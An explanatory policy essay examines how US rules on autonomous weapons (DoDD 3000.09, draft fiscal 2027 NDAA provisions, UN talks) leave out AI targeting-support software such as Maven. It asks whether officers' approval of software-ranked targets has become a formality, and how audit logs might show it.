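Nobody can weigh the evidence for a strike in 14 seconds, so Sankar must have left out the review or assumed that other people would do it. The first is more likely, because he also argued that AI helps staff check targets more consistently. Staff probably spent some of the original 4,000 hours looking at the targets, and a headquarters that adopted his method would have to add that time back elsewhere.

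### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon reissued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes systems that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" munitions, which home in on their target after launch.

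The directive excludes several categories, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Decision-support software probably belongs in the last category. Maven displays evidence, ranks options and relays messages, but it carries no weapon, and a person selects the target. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by a planner probably counts as semi-autonomous, so the directive would govern the missile but not the software used in choosing the target.

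When software sends an approved target straight to a weapon's fire control, as Palantir has described, a lawyer could argue that the platform has become part of the weapon system. Even so, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator selected the target, not on how much thought went into the selection. A weapon might still meet the definition if an officer accepted a software-generated list after a glance.

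The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic testing, and established training and procedures for the weapons it covers. If the directive had covered Maven, the system's lack of formal training would have been much harder to justify. Other policies may still require tests of software like Maven.

The directive also does not define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Arms Control Association noted this omission in both the 2023 edition and the one before it. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a planner may have weeks to decide whether to strike a bridge. But because the directive sets no minimum for any situation, an inspector would struggle to show that a headquarters had fallen below the standard. Campaigners instead want to require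 "meaningful human control," which is intended to be a stronger standard but needs a definition just as much.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since replaced the 2023 directive. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again, and says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Such an update could still leave out software such as Maven unless it also changed which systems the directive covers.

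International talks have the same gap. In November 2026 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, after Russia objected. Banner and Backbone notes that the UN describes these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A treaty based on that description would not have covered a platform that proposes targets for a person to approve.

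### Proposals in Congress

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The draft would write the directive's phrase into law and require that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

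Another provision of the bill matters more for Maven and Thunderforge. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". These platforms are used for planning, so the rule could apply to them even if they are not weapons. But the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so a headquarters might claim to comply because an officer had clicked to approve the finished plan.

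The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. If lawmakers keep the reporting duty limited to autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would not have to report a false summary in Maven that led to a strike on the wrong building. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. The House writes its own version, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it.

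Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called for a human in the loop in every decision to use lethal force. Palantir and the Pentagon say this is already the case, so a law that required only that would probably change little. Jacobs also said that operators continue to trust AI tools too much, and a rule about who approves a strike would not solve that problem. To change practice, lawmakers would have to regulate other parts of the process, such as how much time approvers get or what the logs must contain.

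### Whether approval becomes a formality

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality" because people accept what the machine tells them, Klare reports. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. Mosley answered that commanders act faster because Maven has made the work more efficient. He may be right about why they act faster, but faster work leaves time for verification only if the headquarters doesn't use the time saved to pursue more targets.

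More time would not solve the whole problem, because the software also shapes what the approver thinks about. Suppose Maven lists ten sites in order of importance, and an officer studies each for half an hour, rejects two and approves eight. She has reviewed those ten carefully, but she has not considered the site ranked eleventh or asked whether attacking this kind of site would help the campaign at all. Rejecting two may even make her feel more independent of the list than she was.

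Some evidence supports this concern. Horowitz and Kahn found overtrust among members of the public, and officials described it among Maven's users before the Minab strike, though Sankar disputes the officials' account. Toh and Ayoub say errors in AI-generated intelligence contributed to Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. That case involves a different army and different software, and faulty intelligence doesn't by itself prove that reviewers had stopped checking.

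Defenders of the platforms can reply that people make serious mistakes without such tools. People were responsible for the outdated record behind the Minab strike, for example, and a tired analyst reading forty reports may summarize them worse than Claude or GPT would. A fair test would compare Maven's errors with those of the older process.

Sankar told Fox News that planners once had time for perhaps one attempt at a plan, but can now make 30 and end up with a more refined and accurate plan. This is plausible if they use the extra attempts to find safer ways to strike the same targets, but they could also use them to plan more strikes.

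Sankar's historical evidence is weaker. He said that only 6 percent of bombs in the Second World War hit their target and that the bombardment before the Normandy landings killed 50,000 French civilians. Even if the 6 percent figure is accurate, it measures aim, which guided weapons have greatly improved, and the mistake at Minab was not one of aim. He speculated that the Minab investigation would show that more sophisticated technology would prevent such harm.

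The more promising part of the reply is that software can log which version of a file an officer saw and when. A signature on a paper target list proves little except that someone signed it. Karp's February 2026 letter to shareholders praised "functional audit logs" as a way to catch external and internal threats, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* (2026). He was writing about privacy, but the same records could help an investigator examine a strike.

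There is much less evidence that logs have improved accountability for strikes. No public investigation appears to have used Maven's logs to explain a mistaken attack, and the Pentagon has not released its report on Minab. The military controls access to the records, and Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon can get all the data it needs from its suppliers' proprietary systems. An incomplete log could also lead an investigator to see only an officer's mistake, if it recorded the officer's click but not the ranking that had put the site at the top of the list.

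The Pentagon may already have some of the data needed to settle whether officers' approval of targets is a formality. If Maven records when an officer opens a target's file and when the officer approves or rejects it, analysts could calculate each headquarters' typical review time and rejection rate. Palantir could truthfully say that a human was in the loop even if officers took 20 seconds and rejected almost nothing, but it would be hard to call their approval a formality if they typically took 20 minutes and rejected one target in ten.
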